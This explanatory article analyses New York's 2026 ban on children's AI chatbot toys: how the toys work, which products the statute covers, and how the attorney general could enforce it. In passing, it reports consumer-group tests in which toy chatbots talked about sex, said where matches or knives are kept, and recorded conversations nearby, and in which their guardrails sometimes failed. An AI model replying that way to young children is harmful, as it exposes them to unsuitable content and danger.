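# New York's five-year ban on AI chatbot toys

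## What an AI chatbot toy is and what New York did

On November 24, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that bans the manufacture, distribution and sale of children's toys with built-in AI chatbots for five years. The ban starts 90 days later, on February 22, 2027, according to Giella's *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (2026), so it will not apply during the 2026 holiday season. A company that breaks the law can face a civil penalty (a court-ordered payment to the state that does not involve a criminal conviction) of up to $15,000 a day for each violation, according to the news site FingerLakes1.com's *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026).

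The law defines a "chatbot toy" as a children's toy with an AI companion inside it or integrated with it. An AI companion is an AI system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship with its user. Most chatbot toys on sale are stuffed animals, dolls or small robots that connect to the internet and hold open-ended spoken conversations. Makers tend to sell them as a friend, a tutor or both.

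### How a chatbot toy works

An AI chatbot toy might be a plush rabbit that a five-year-old can ask, "Why does the moon follow our car?" The rabbit contains a microphone, a speaker, a small computer and a wireless connection. These parts are inexpensive and don't have to be built into the toy's body. The company FoloToy, for example, puts the electronics of its teddy bears in a removable box. The toy needs the internet because the heavy computing happens on servers elsewhere.

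The microphone turns the child's voice into a digital recording. A toy can wait for a button press or a spoken name before it starts recording. But testers found that two toys, a rocket from the company Curio and a robotic pet from Ropet, picked up nearby conversation whenever they were on, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

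Speech recognition software then converts the recording into text. If it transcribes "moon" as "moo", every later step uses the wrong word. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, tried three chatbot toys for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) and found significant problems with voice recognition, including toys that switched on when nobody had addressed them.

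Next, the toy maker's software adds text to the child's sentence. It puts written instructions in front, something like "You are a cheerful rabbit talking to a young child. Keep your answers short. Do not discuss violence." It usually adds the conversation so far, and it may add stored details such as the child's name. The child doesn't hear this added text, which goes over the internet with the child's sentence to a large language model, an AI system that a developer has trained on large amounts of text and that generates replies to what a user says or writes.

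The model builds its reply one word, or part of a word, at a time. It computes how likely each possible next piece is given all the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The pick normally involves some chance, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Before the reply goes back to the toy, a separate program may check it and swap in a harmless line ("Let's talk about something else!") if it finds a problem. Speech software turns the approved text into a voice, and the rabbit's speaker plays it. The whole process takes perhaps a second or two. Some newer models take in and produce sound directly, without converting speech to text and back, but the data still travels from the toy to the server and back.

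Talking toys are much older than AI chatbot toys. Chatty Cathy, a doll that Mattel sold in the 1960s, played one of a few recorded phrases when a child pulled a string. Mattel's Hello Barbie of 2015 looks closer to a chatbot toy, since it sent the child's speech over the internet for software to interpret. But the software only chose among lines that writers had composed beforehand. A parent or regulator could, in principle, have read everything that either doll would say.

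Nobody can check every reply a chatbot might generate. If the model has just ten sensible choices for each word of a 20-word answer, a single question has 10<sup>20</sup> possible answers, and checking a million of them every second would take about three million years. That number somewhat exaggerates the difficulty, because the great majority of the answers would be harmless and many would be nearly identical. But it covers only one question from one child at the start of a conversation. Children can say anything, and each reply also depends on the earlier turns.

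A toy maker has to test a sample of a chatbot's replies and infer the rest. A thousand acceptable answers are good evidence about typical replies, but much weaker evidence about rare ones or about replies after twenty minutes of rambling talk. Some of that evidence goes out of date if the maker switches models or the supplier updates the existing one.

Instead of a full check, makers rely on guardrails, which are the instructions, filters and other measures meant to keep a chatbot's replies suitable for its users. Written instructions are more text for the model to take into account, so they make unsuitable replies less likely but can't rule them out. A filter is more reliable, but someone has to decide what it should block. Obscene words are easy to list, but "The matches are usually in a kitchen drawer" contains none, and it is a good answer for an adult though not for a young child. A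 filter strict enough to catch every sentence of that kind would also block a lot of what children innocently want to know.

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), a consumer group that publishes a yearly toy safety report called *Trouble in Toyland*, began testing chatbot toys in 2025. It found that some companies had added guardrails to make their toys more child-appropriate than the chatbots adults use, but that these guardrails "vary in effectiveness – and at times, can break down entirely" (reprinted in FlowingData, 2025). Common Sense Media says the gaps arise because a developer trains a model on material for adults and someone else adds the child-safety layer afterwards.

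### Who supplies the model

The company whose name is on the toy usually didn't build the model inside it. Training a leading large language model costs far more than a small toy company could spend, but renting one is cheap. AI companies sell access through an API, a connection over which a customer's software sends text to the model and gets text back, for a small fee each time. R.J. Cross, who leads PIRG's work on the toys, told Giella in *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York* (2026) that toy makers are paying for general-purpose models that the AI companies describe as designed for adults.

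OpenAI's terms require users of ChatGPT, its chatbot, to be at least 13, but its stated policy leaves room for other companies to put its models in toys for younger children, including three-year-olds. The age limit applies to the person who opens a ChatGPT account, while a toy company signs up as a developer under different rules. An OpenAI representative told Ars Technica, for *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, that companies whose products use its technology and target children must obtain parental consent and follow the relevant child protection and privacy laws. These include the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), the US federal law on collecting personal data online from children under 13.

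PIRG's March 2026 report, *Not for Kids. Found in Toys.*, concluded that developers across the industry, not just those using OpenAI's models, often escape the age restrictions that AI companies place on users, as NBC News reported in *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*. PIRG's researchers also applied for developer access and noted what each AI company asked. According to Futurism's *Model Behavior*, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI wanted basic information such as an email address and a credit card number, with "no substantive vetting questions". Only Anthropic asked what the testers meant to build and whether it was for minors, which is a modest hurdle because an applicant can lie. The researchers then built a chatbot that simulated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each time.

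The same PIRG report found more than two dozen toys whose online advertising named a leading AI model, according to NBC News. Da Costa, in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, went further and took this widely repeated count to mean that more than 20 toys run on OpenAI's technology. Advertising is weaker evidence than a toy's internet traffic, because sellers have an obvious reason to name a famous model even if the toy doesn't use it. OpenAI itself may not always know who is using its models. In December 2025, it told Ars Technica that it was investigating whether Alilo, the maker of a talking plastic bunny, was sending traffic through OpenAI's API.

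The best-documented case is FoloToy's bear, Kumma. FoloToy said the bear used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, according to NBC News' *AI kids' toys talk about sex*. In November 2025 the consumer group PIRG reported that Kumma would talk at length about sex. A day later OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, and FoloToy temporarily took the bear off the market. The timing suggests that OpenAI had not been checking the bear's conversations before PIRG did. Kumma has since returned to sale, and Giella still describes it as a ChatGPT product, but also quotes PIRG's 2026 finding that it is "now less transparent what AI model is powering its conversation." Given the suspension, PIRG's less specific description seems safer.

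OpenAI also has a direct partnership with Mattel, the maker of Barbie and one of the largest toy companies in the world, but the partnership has so far produced much less than the small firms have. Mattel announced the collaboration in June 2025. It told Fortune (2025) that it planned to reveal something toward the end of that year, that it would keep full control of the products, and that it was not licensing its characters to OpenAI. Mattel then confirmed to Axios (*Scoop*, December 2025) that it had nothing planned for the holidays. It now says that a first product will be for "older customers and families", a choice that MediaPost attributes to OpenAI's 13-and-over limit. Such a product would probably fall outside New York's ban, which covers toys for children aged 12 or younger.

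In January 2026, California state senator Steve Padilla asked both companies whether any of the products would act as friends or companions, what safety testing they would go through, when the first would come out, and whether regulators could see it beforehand (Padilla, 2026). In November 2026, PIRG was still urging the companies to publish more about their partnership before releasing anything. It is unclear whether a first product is close or Mattel has quietly dropped the idea.

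### What is on sale

Smaller and newer companies have filled the gap. The Miko 3, at the expensive end, is a $300 robot with a screen for a face, which its maker markets for ages 5 to 10. It chats, plays games, tells stories and gives lessons, and it has optional facial recognition. Parents can switch the chatbot off entirely and keep the other features. That option makes less sense for Curio's soft toys, which do little except talk. They include the rocket, called Grok, and a banana slug named Professor Linus, and Curio advertises their conversations as "endless".

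Kumma costs $99, and FoloToy markets its plush toys to children as young as three. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny is also for ages three and up, and its chatbot costs a further $4.99 a month. Subscriptions suit these toys because every exchange with the chatbot uses computing that somebody has to pay for, whereas a doll with recorded phrases costs its maker nothing once it has left the factory. Common Sense Media found that some toys cap free use at 30 hours a month.

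The wider market is large, and its age labeling is inconsistent. In November 2026, a coalition of more than 155 child-safety groups and experts found over 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site, priced from $29 to $499. Many of the listings promoted a toy for children as young as three but elsewhere gave its age range as 16 to 18. One plush bunny for ages three and up could connect to ChatGPT. Common Sense Media also found cuddly, colorful toys labeled 13+ in advertisements full of children between three and eight. These inconsistencies matter because the law depends on the age a toy is meant for.

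It is hard to say how many families own these toys, because listings on sites such as Amazon show what is for sale but not how many have sold. The closest measure of demand is a Common Sense Media survey of 1,004 parents of children up to age 8, conducted in early December 2025. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reported that 49% of them had bought such a toy or were considering it. That figure shows broad interest, but it includes parents who were only considering a purchase, so the share with a chatbot toy at home was lower, possibly much lower. The attraction seems to be mainly educational. In Common Sense Media's polling, 70% of parents said it was extremely or very important that an AI toy help their child learn.

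The Amazon count is already out of date. By December 2, 2026, the retailer was well on its way to removing most toys with AI chatbots from its site, according to the advocacy group Fairplay (Tangermann, *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*, 2026). The affected brands included Miko, Curio and Alilo. eBay had not followed, and several of the makers also sell from their own websites.

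## Which toys the law covers

New York's ban covers only "chatbot toys", which the law defines more narrowly than most people would, so a toy can contain an AI chatbot and still be legal to sell after the ban begins. The final text, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines a chatbot toy as an AI companion "embedded in or integrated with a children's toy". It takes its definition of "AI companion" from an earlier New York law and its definition of "children's toy" from a federal law on chemicals in plastic. A product must meet both definitions to fall under the ban.

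### What makes a chatbot an AI companion

New York wrote its definition of an AI companion for a law that doesn't mention toys. That law took effect on November 5, 2025. It requires companies to remind users that they are talking to a computer program and to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

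Under the New York State Senate's *§ 1700. Definitions* (2025), an AI companion is an AI system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user" by:

- keeping information about earlier interactions or sessions, and about the user's preferences, to personalize the conversation and keep the user engaged;
- asking questions about emotions that the user did not prompt and that go beyond a direct reply; and
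- keeping up an ongoing dialogue about matters personal to the user.

The definition includes platonic interactions and companionship, not only romantic relationships, so a toy that acts as a best friend fits it closely.

The "and" before the last item means that a system must do all of these things, not just one. Morrison Foerster reads the list this way, as do Davis Polk in *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* and Mitrani in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. These law firms' notes to clients don't bind a court, but the sentence is hard to read any other way.

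Suppose a plush rabbit learns on Monday that a girl is nervous about her swimming lessons. On Wednesday, while she is telling it about dinosaurs, it asks whether she is still scared of the water, and they talk about the lessons for ten minutes. This rabbit meets the definition because it remembers what it learned, asks about her feelings unprompted and holds a personal conversation. A rabbit that remembered the lessons but mentioned them only when the girl brought them up would not meet it, because it would never ask about her feelings unprompted.

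The law's wording leaves room for dispute over a toy that forgets everything when it is switched off. Such a toy still has some memory while it is on, because the model receives the conversation so far with each new sentence. The definition refers to "prior interactions or user sessions", which suggests that an interaction can be smaller than a session, so a remark from five minutes ago might count. But the relationship must also be "sustained", a word that fits poorly with a toy that starts over each time it is switched on. Most courts would probably agree with the maker that the law doesn't cover it.

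The word "designed" could cause more trouble. A language model may ask a child how she feels because of its training, without any instruction from the toy company. A Mondaq client alert, *New York's safeguards for AI companions are now in effect*, interprets the definition as including chatbots that merely act as companions, whatever their designers intended. The statute's wording favors a narrower reading, but a court can infer design from evidence such as written instructions telling the model to be the child's best friend, software that stores a profile of the child's worries, or advertising. *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition* (Verghese, 2026) reports that several Amazon listings promised "emotional growth tracking". A seller who promises that will struggle to argue that the toy's questions about feelings are unintended.

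The definition excludes customer service systems, systems that businesses use internally, and systems designed and marketed primarily for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance. None of these exclusions fits a toy well. There is no exclusion for education, although makers often sell these toys as tutors. A company could argue that answering a five-year-old's questions about the moon is "research assistance", but that argument seems weak. The company would have a much better defense if its tutoring toy didn't behave like a friend.

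### The October 2026 chatbot law

New York enacted another chatbot law, with a much broader definition, shortly before the toy ban. Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It prohibits a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot interacts with anyone under 18, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026).

The law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines a "covered AI companion" as a generative AI system that people use in ordinary language, in writing or sound, and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". Nearly every toy that uses a large language model would qualify, even if it doesn't remember the child or ask about feelings.

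The toy ban uses the narrower definition in section 1700 rather than this broader term. The October law expressly leaves the article containing that section unchanged, so the narrower definition still determines which toys New York bans.

Both laws create an "article 48" of the General Business Law and put their definitions in section 1800. Someone who reads the wrong section 1800 would think the toy ban covers far more than it does.

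The broader definition also weakens any claim that the narrow one was a mistake, because it shows that lawmakers knew how to describe any conversational AI system. Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the toy bill in the Senate, was also a sponsor of the October law, and Hochul signed the two 27 days apart. Lawmakers may not have thought to update the toy bill, but a court would normally apply the words the legislature passed.

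### What makes a product a children's toy

New York's law adopts the federal definition of a children's toy, along with any future federal replacement for it. The definition comes from a 2008 law that restricts phthalates, chemicals that make plastic softer. Govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* defines a children's toy as a consumer product that the manufacturer designed or intended for a child aged 12 or younger, "for use by the child when the child plays".

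A manufacturer can't escape just by printing a higher age on the box. The federal law lists factors for deciding the intended age:

- the manufacturer's statement about the product's use, including a label, if that statement is reasonable;
- whether the packaging, display, promotion or advertising presents the product as suitable for children of that age;
- whether consumers commonly recognize it as meant for them; and
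- the age guidelines that staff at the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal product safety agency, issued in 2002, or their successors.

The law gives these factors no weights, so a court would have to balance them. New York's text cites the whole federal subsection, which contains both the definition and the factors, so the factors presumably apply to the ban too.

It is less clear whether the law covers products for mixed ages. Federal law has a separate category, "children's product", for products "primarily intended" for a child of 12 or younger, which the Commission discusses in the Federal Register (2010). The definition of a children's toy doesn't include the word "primarily", so a robot intended for ages 8 to 14 could count as one even if teenagers buy most of them. A maker would argue that this reading makes the age limit meaningless, and that a few younger users don't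 turn a teenager's gadget into a children's toy.

The product also has to be for play. That is easy to show for a doll, but harder for a desk lamp that helps with homework. Federal law has a separate category, "child care articles", for products that help children aged 3 and younger to sleep or eat, and New York did not borrow that definition. A talking sleep aid shaped like a plush lamb would probably still be a toy, since small children play with plush lambs, but a plain plastic one with the same chatbot might not be.

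### Applying the definitions

The table gives the likely result for some common designs.

| Product | AI companion? | Children's toy? | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plush bear for ages 3 and up that remembers the child, asks about feelings and discusses family life | Yes | Yes | Clearly yes |
| Plush toy that answers questions but keeps no memory between sessions | Probably not | Yes | Probably not, but a court might have to decide what counts as memory |
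| Doll that plays recorded lines | No | Yes | Clearly no |
| Children's robot with a companion chatbot that parents can switch off | Yes | Yes | Probably yes; unclear if the maker sells it with the chatbot off |
| Phone app that supplies a plush toy's companion conversations | Yes | Yes, for the plush toy | Probably yes if the app speaks through the toy; otherwise unclear |
| Ordinary smart speaker | Possibly | No | Clearly no |
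| Companion toy advertised for age 3 but listed as 16 and over | Yes | Very likely | Very likely yes |

Memory alone does not bring a toy under the law. A toy bear that stored a boy's name, greeted him with "Good morning, Leo" and otherwise only answered questions about animals would fall outside the definition.

The law does not cover a doll that only plays recorded lines, even if one of them is "How are you feeling today?", because playing a recording involves no AI. New York's definition covers artificial intelligence in general, not only generative AI. A modern doll with scripted replies like Hello Barbie's could therefore be an AI companion if it interpreted speech, built up a profile of the child and chose questions about her feelings, even if a person had written and approved every line.

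The robot in the table resembles the Miko 3. Giella reports that its maker calls it an "educational robot" but also markets it as a "companion" that helps children express their feelings. The marketing is evidence of a simulated relationship, though someone would still have to show that the robot asks unprompted questions about emotions. If it does, the off switch probably won't exempt it, because the ban applies to making and selling the toy, and the definition has no exception for a feature that a parent can disable later. A New York version with the chatbot permanently removed would be allowed. A court would have to decide whether the ban covers a version sold with the chatbot off, since the companion would be missing at the moment of sale but parents could easily turn it on through a software setting.

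The phrase "embedded in or integrated with" is harder to apply to apps and removable parts. Read strictly, "embedded" might cover very few toys, because the language model normally runs on a distant server. "Integrated with" covers toys that rely on a server, and it should also cover a phone app that sends its replies through a bear's speaker. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a plush toy with no electronics when the child chats with an animated version of it on a tablet, because the toy and the app share a character and may be sold together but have no working connection.

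FoloToy's removable electronics box raises a similar difficulty. Selling the bear and the box together looks like a clear case of integration, provided the chatbot is a companion. If a company sold them separately, the bear would be an ordinary stuffed animal, and the state would have to argue either that the box is a toy or that the two are a single product.

The law does not cover a smart speaker designed for the whole household, even if children talk to it all day. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots exempts some voice assistants, as Davis Polk notes, but New York's definition has no such exception. An owl-shaped speaker with games and stories for six-year-olds would therefore not be exempt as a voice assistant if its chatbot acted as a companion.

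Most of the factors suggest that the law covers the toy with conflicting ages. An online age setting of "16 to 18" is hardly a reasonable statement about a plush bunny whose title reads "for kids 3+". Parents would recognize the bunny as a small child's toy, and the advertising presents it as one. The seller's best argument is that the definition depends on the manufacturer's design or intent, while someone else wrote the listing. That could matter because Verghese reports that little-known third-party vendors sold most of the toys. But the advertising factor isn't limited to the manufacturer's advertisements, and the bunny itself is good evidence that the manufacturer meant it for small children. A cute desktop robot that its maker consistently sells to adults would be a much harder case for the state.

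### Companion toys and toys with any chatbot

News reports usually describe a broader ban than the one in the statute. The headline *New York state bans AI chatbot toys for kids* (Dent, 2026) doesn't mention companions, and the wording of *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (Hughes, 2026) could cover a toy car with AI steering. King (2026), in *New York bans AI chatbot toys*, gives talking stuffed animals, dolls and robots as examples. Giella describes a pause on all toys that let children talk to AI chatbots.

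The sponsor's remarks encouraged this reading. City & State (2026) reported that before Gounardes introduced the bill, he told an audience there was "no way in hell" that a teddy bear or a Barbie should contain a chatbot. A bill that matched this remark would have covered any chatbot in a children's toy.

The difference may be small for toys already on sale, because companies sell many of them as friends. Common Sense Media calls the three toys it tested (Grem, Bondu and Miko 3) "AI companion toys". That is the reviewer's description, not a legal finding, and a toy can call itself a friend without asking unprompted questions about feelings. Still, advertising a toy as a companion makes it harder to argue that it isn't one.

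The difference could grow once makers redesign their products. A company could erase the toy's memory after each session and instruct the model not to ask about emotions. Neither change is expensive. The company could then sell the toy in New York again with the same language model and microphone. The instruction might occasionally fail, as guardrails do, but the company could argue with some justification that it had designed the toy not to be a companion.

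Whether this is a loophole depends on which harm the law is meant to prevent. If the aim is to keep children from becoming attached to a machine that imitates a friend, a less friendly toy is a success. R.J. Cross of PIRG told Giella that there could be room for toys that are "really educational tools", though she doesn't think the current products qualify. The narrow definition works poorly against unsuitable talk or data collection, because a toy with no memory can still explain how to light a match, and its microphone can still send a child's voice to a server.

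The October law will close part of this gap. Its broader definition should cover a redesigned toy, and its list of unsafe features includes sexually explicit replies, claims to be alive and suggestions of a personal relationship with the child. A company can avoid those limits only for users it has determined are not minors, so they would apply to a toy for five-year-olds. But the list doesn't include recording a child's voice, or telling a child where the kitchen knives are when the conversation is unrelated to self-harm.

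## What the law forbids and how it is enforced

From February 22, 2027, nobody may make or sell a chatbot toy in New York, but families may still own and use one. Section 1801 of the final text, the New York State Assembly's *Prohibition on Chatbot Toys* (2026), contains the ban, and Section 1802 lets the state's attorney general, currently Letitia James, enforce it. The ban applies to everyone, but the attorney general can sue only an "operator", and it is uncertain whether an ordinary toy shop is one.

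### The forbidden acts

Section 1801 forbids any person or business to do five things with a chatbot toy "in this state":

- manufacture it;
- exchange it;
- hold it for sale;
- distribute it; or
- sell it.

A shop that keeps a chatbot toy in its stockroom for customers is holding it for sale, even if nobody buys it. The same wording probably covers a New York warehouse that stores toys for buyers in Ohio, since the toys are held in New York. The law has no exception for stock bought before the ban, so a retailer has to sell leftover toys or move them out of the state before February 22.

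The law does not forbid buying, owning or using a chatbot toy. Families don't have to surrender toys they already own, according to FingerLakes1.com's guide for shoppers, *New York’s chatbot-toy ban leaves holiday shoppers with a decision to make* (2026). A parent who orders a banned toy in March 2027 doesn't break the law, though the seller probably does.

The law doesn't forbid running the chatbot, so it doesn't protect children who already have these toys. A chatbot toy depends on its maker's servers, and a company that sold a talking bunny in December 2026 can still answer a child's questions and charge the family a monthly subscription in 2028.

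Other New York laws do apply to those conversations. The 2025 AI companion law requires reminders at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues (New York State Senate, *Notifications*, 2025). The October law's limits on unsafe features will also apply once that law takes effect in January.

### Resale, gifts and returns

Section 1801 does not distinguish between new and used toys, or between businesses and private people. A father who sold his daughter's old robot online would be selling a chatbot toy, two parents who swapped such toys would be exchanging them, and a charity shop that stocked a donated one would be holding it for sale.

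The law is less clear about gifts. "Distribute" can mean to hand something out free, so a company that gave away sample toys at a street fair would almost certainly break the law. A grandmother who gives her grandson one bear isn't distributing bears in the ordinary sense. The state is very unlikely to sue her or the father with the robot, and section 1802 may not allow it to, since neither of them seems to be an operator.

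Returns could cause a more everyday problem. If a toy bought in December breaks in March, the shop can refund the customer, but replacing it with another chatbot toy looks like an exchange or a distribution.

### Online sellers outside New York

The words "in this state" clearly exclude manufacturing toys in China, even if the toys later reach New York. It is harder to say where a sale happens when a company in California ships a toy to a family in Buffalo. The company could argue that it made the sale in California, where it took the order and packed the box. The state would answer that the buyer, the payment and the toy's destination were all in New York.

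The October law, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), lets the attorney general act against "any person, within or outside the state", and applies to conduct that occurs "in whole or in part" in New York. The toy ban lacks this wording, so a seller could argue that the ban is more limited. That argument would probably fail for direct sales to New Yorkers, because the ban would accomplish very little if any shop could avoid it by mailing toys from New Jersey.

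New York's enforcement of its restrictions on realistic toy guns also suggests that being out of state won't protect sellers. In August 2015, Walmart, Amazon and other large retailers agreed to pay more than $300,000 over alleged online sales of such guns to New Yorkers, Fortune (2015) reported. That December, thirty companies that sold through Amazon's marketplace agreed to stop selling the guns to New York residents, according to a later Fortune article (2015).

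Walmart settled again in May 2025. Other companies had sold toy guns through its website, and Walmart had shipped nine of them to New York addresses, NY State of Politics (2025) reported. The settlement cost Walmart $16,000, according to Audacy. All of these cases were settled, so no judge decided where the sales took place, and the toy-gun law is worded differently from the chatbot-toy ban. But they show that the attorney general's office is willing to pursue sales to New Yorkers wherever the seller is, and to hold a marketplace responsible for as few as nine toys.

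### How a case would proceed

Suppose a company is still selling a talking toy rabbit to New York families through its own website in March 2027. The company also runs the rabbit's chatbot, so it is clearly an operator.

The attorney general's staff would start by gathering evidence, perhaps by buying a rabbit, recording several days of conversation with it and saving the company's advertisements. To win, they would need to show that the rabbit is a children's toy and that its chatbot is an AI companion. The attorney general can sue before proving this, and only has to believe, from evidence "satisfactory to them", that an operator has broken the ban or is about to. The state could therefore act against a company that had announced a delivery date but not yet sold anything.

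The attorney general's office would probably send a letter before suing. In the 2015 toy-gun case, it sent the retailers cease-and-desist letters, which are formal demands to stop, and then settled with them. The toy ban doesn't require such a letter. Another New York business law gives a defendant at least five days' notice before the state asks for an injunction, but section 1802 has no notice period of its own and no grace period for fixing the problem.

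If the company didn't settle, the attorney general would sue on behalf of the people of New York and ask for an injunction, a court order to stop selling the rabbit. A lawsuit can take a year or more, so the state would probably also ask for a preliminary injunction, which applies during the case. Section 1802 allows this under article 63 of the state's civil practice rules. The opening section of that article, the New York State Senate's *Grounds for preliminary injunction and temporary restraining order* (2014), lets a judge stop conduct that would injure the plaintiff during the case, if the plaintiff also seeks a final order against it. The judge can also issue a temporary restraining order, which lasts until the hearing on the preliminary injunction, but the state must show that "immediate and irreparable injury, loss or damage" will otherwise result. New York judges normally also consider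 how likely the plaintiff is to win and which side an order would hurt more.

To win the case itself, the state must satisfy the court that the company broke the ban, but section 1802 doesn't require proof that the rabbit injured anyone. This helps the state a great deal, because it would be very hard to show that a particular toy made a particular child withdrawn. It is much easier to show that the toy meets the definition and that the company sold it. Wording like section 1802's is common in New York's business laws.

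It is less clear how much this wording helps at the start of a case. Article 63 refers to injury to the plaintiff, and the company could argue that section 1802 removes the need to prove injury only after a court has found a violation. The state could reply that selling a toy the legislature has banned is itself an injury to the public. The state's argument seems stronger, because lawmakers would have had little reason to mention article 63 if the state still had to find an injured child before using it.

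If the state won, the judge could order the company to stop for as long as the ban lasts and to pay a civil penalty. The judge would set the amount, up to the legal maximum, and the law lists no factors for deciding it.

The toy ban gives the attorney general fewer remedies than two related laws do. Under the October law, the state can seek refunds, a company's profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. The 2025 AI companion law lets the state seek any other remedy the court finds appropriate and sends the penalties to a suicide prevention fund (New York State Senate, *Enforcement*, 2025). The toy ban has neither provision and doesn't mention recalls. A family that bought an illegally sold toy could not use section 1802 to get its money back.

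The text of the ban also gives families no right to sue, leaving enforcement to the attorney general alone. The 2025 law has an almost identical enforcement clause, which the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, writing in the National Law Review, reads as providing no private right of action. New York courts occasionally infer such a right from a law that doesn't mention one, but they are reluctant to do so when lawmakers have assigned enforcement to a public official. Parents whose child was harmed could still sue under ordinary law, for example over a defective product. California's companion chatbot law, by contrast, gives injured people a right to sue under the law itself.

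### Whether a shop is an operator

The company with the rabbit is an easy case because it both sells the toy and runs the chatbot. Shops that don't operate the chatbot sell many of these toys. They still break section 1801, which binds every "person, firm, corporation" and so on. But section 1802 lets the attorney general sue only an operator, which the law defines as a person or business that "operates or provides an AI companion in a children's toy". To sue a shop, the state would have to argue that selling the toy "provides" the AI companion inside it.

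That is a natural use of the word, since a shop that sells a flashlight with batteries in it provides the batteries. Section 1802 also refers to operators who commit "any of the acts" that the law forbids. Those acts include selling toys and holding them for sale, which are mainly things that shops do.

The state's best argument for treating a shop as an operator is that otherwise toys could be on sale illegally in New York and possibly nobody would have to pay a penalty. For example, a company in Shenzhen might make a toy bear, run its chatbot and sell a thousand of the bears to a wholesaler in New Jersey, which sells fifty to a toy shop in Albany. If the shop isn't an operator, the attorney general can't use section 1802 against it. The company in Shenzhen is an operator, but it made the bears in China and sold them in New Jersey, so it may not have done anything forbidden in New York,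 though the state could claim that it distributed them there through the wholesaler.

The wording of the law nevertheless gives shops several good arguments. In defining a "user", the law lists the kinds of business that can't be one, and it names "operator", "manufacturer", "seller", "reseller" and "distributor" separately. If every seller were an operator, there would be no need to list both. But the list also includes "commercial provider", and the law defines an operator as someone who operates or provides an AI companion. The items plainly overlap, which weakens this argument.

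The 2025 AI companion law is better evidence for the shops. Its enforcement clause is also limited to operators, and section 1802 seems to copy much of that clause. Operators must give the three-hourly reminders and have the suicide protocol set out in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, and a toy shop can't do either. If "operator" has the same meaning in both laws, it refers to a company with some control over the chatbot. The state could answer that the 2025 law wasn't written with shops in mind, whereas the toy ban is mostly about selling.

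The bill's history also favors the shops. Its first draft, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Chatbot Toys* (2026), let the attorney general sue any person or business that broke the ban. A court could infer that lawmakers later narrowed the clause on purpose.

The retailers seem to have a slightly better case on the wording alone. A judge might still decide against them, because courts try not to read a law in a way that defeats its purpose. Hughes reports that the law applies to both online and brick-and-mortar retailers. That is correct about the ban in section 1801, but it doesn't settle whether the state can collect a penalty from them.

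Despite this gap, the attorney general has another way to reach shops. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, as quoted in a court decision on the legal website Leagle, allows a suit against "any person" who commits "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts" in business. A shop that repeatedly sold chatbot toys would seem to fit. Some New York laws, including one on the New York State Senate's website, explicitly connect their violations to this power. The toy ban doesn't, but the power is general, so the omission probably makes little difference. The state could use it to get an order stopping the sales, but not to collect the toy ban's daily penalty from a shop that isn't an "operator".

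### What a violation could cost

One violation that lasts 30 days can cost $450,000 at the maximum of $15,000 a day, about what FoloToy would take in from selling 4,500 of its $99 bears. That could easily be more than a small toy company earns in New York.

The total could be much higher or somewhat lower, because the law doesn't define a single violation. Suppose that an online seller, whom a court has found to be an operator, keeps 20 identical bears in a New York warehouse for 30 days. It advertises them in two listings and sells all 20 to New Yorkers on the last day. The maximum depends on what the court counts:

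| What counts as one violation | Calculation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each sale, lasting one day | 20 × $15,000 | $300,000 |
| The seller's conduct as a whole | 30 × $15,000 | $450,000 |
| Each listing | 2 × 30 × $15,000 | $900,000 |
| Each bear, for every day in the warehouse | 20 × 30 × $15,000 | $9,000,000 |

Counting listings is the hardest of these to defend, since advertising a toy isn't one of the forbidden acts. Counting individual bears has some support in the text, which forbids holding or selling "any chatbot toy". The phrase "for each violation" also shows that penalties can add up. But a court might hesitate to fine someone $9 million for $2,000 worth of bears without clearer instructions from lawmakers.

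New York's law on social media companies' terms of service is clearer. It has the same $15,000 daily maximum, but it lists the failures that put a company in violation on a given day, such as not posting its terms, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1103*.

Actual penalties may be far below the maximum. In the 2015 toy-gun settlements, the retailers agreed to pay $50 for each online sale and $2,000 each toward the attorney general's costs, according to the law firm Arent Fox's *New York Regulators Reach Settlement with Retailers*. The settlements are a precedent for calculating penalties by the sale, but they were negotiated and involved a different law. A high maximum still helps the state negotiate, because a company that refuses to settle can't be sure how a judge would count violations.

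### Start date, end date and possible changes

The ban takes effect on the ninetieth day after Hochul signed it, which is February 22, 2027, counting November 25 as the first day. Sales before that date are legal, and the state can't penalize them later.

The law expires on February 22, 2032, five years after it takes effect. Hughes describes the ban as running through 2031, but it lasts about seven weeks longer. It will cover five holiday seasons, from 2027 to 2031. After it expires, companies can sell chatbot toys in New York again unless lawmakers renew the ban or pass another restriction. A company that broke the ban in its last month could still be penalized afterward, because New York's General Construction Law preserves penalties incurred before a law's repeal.

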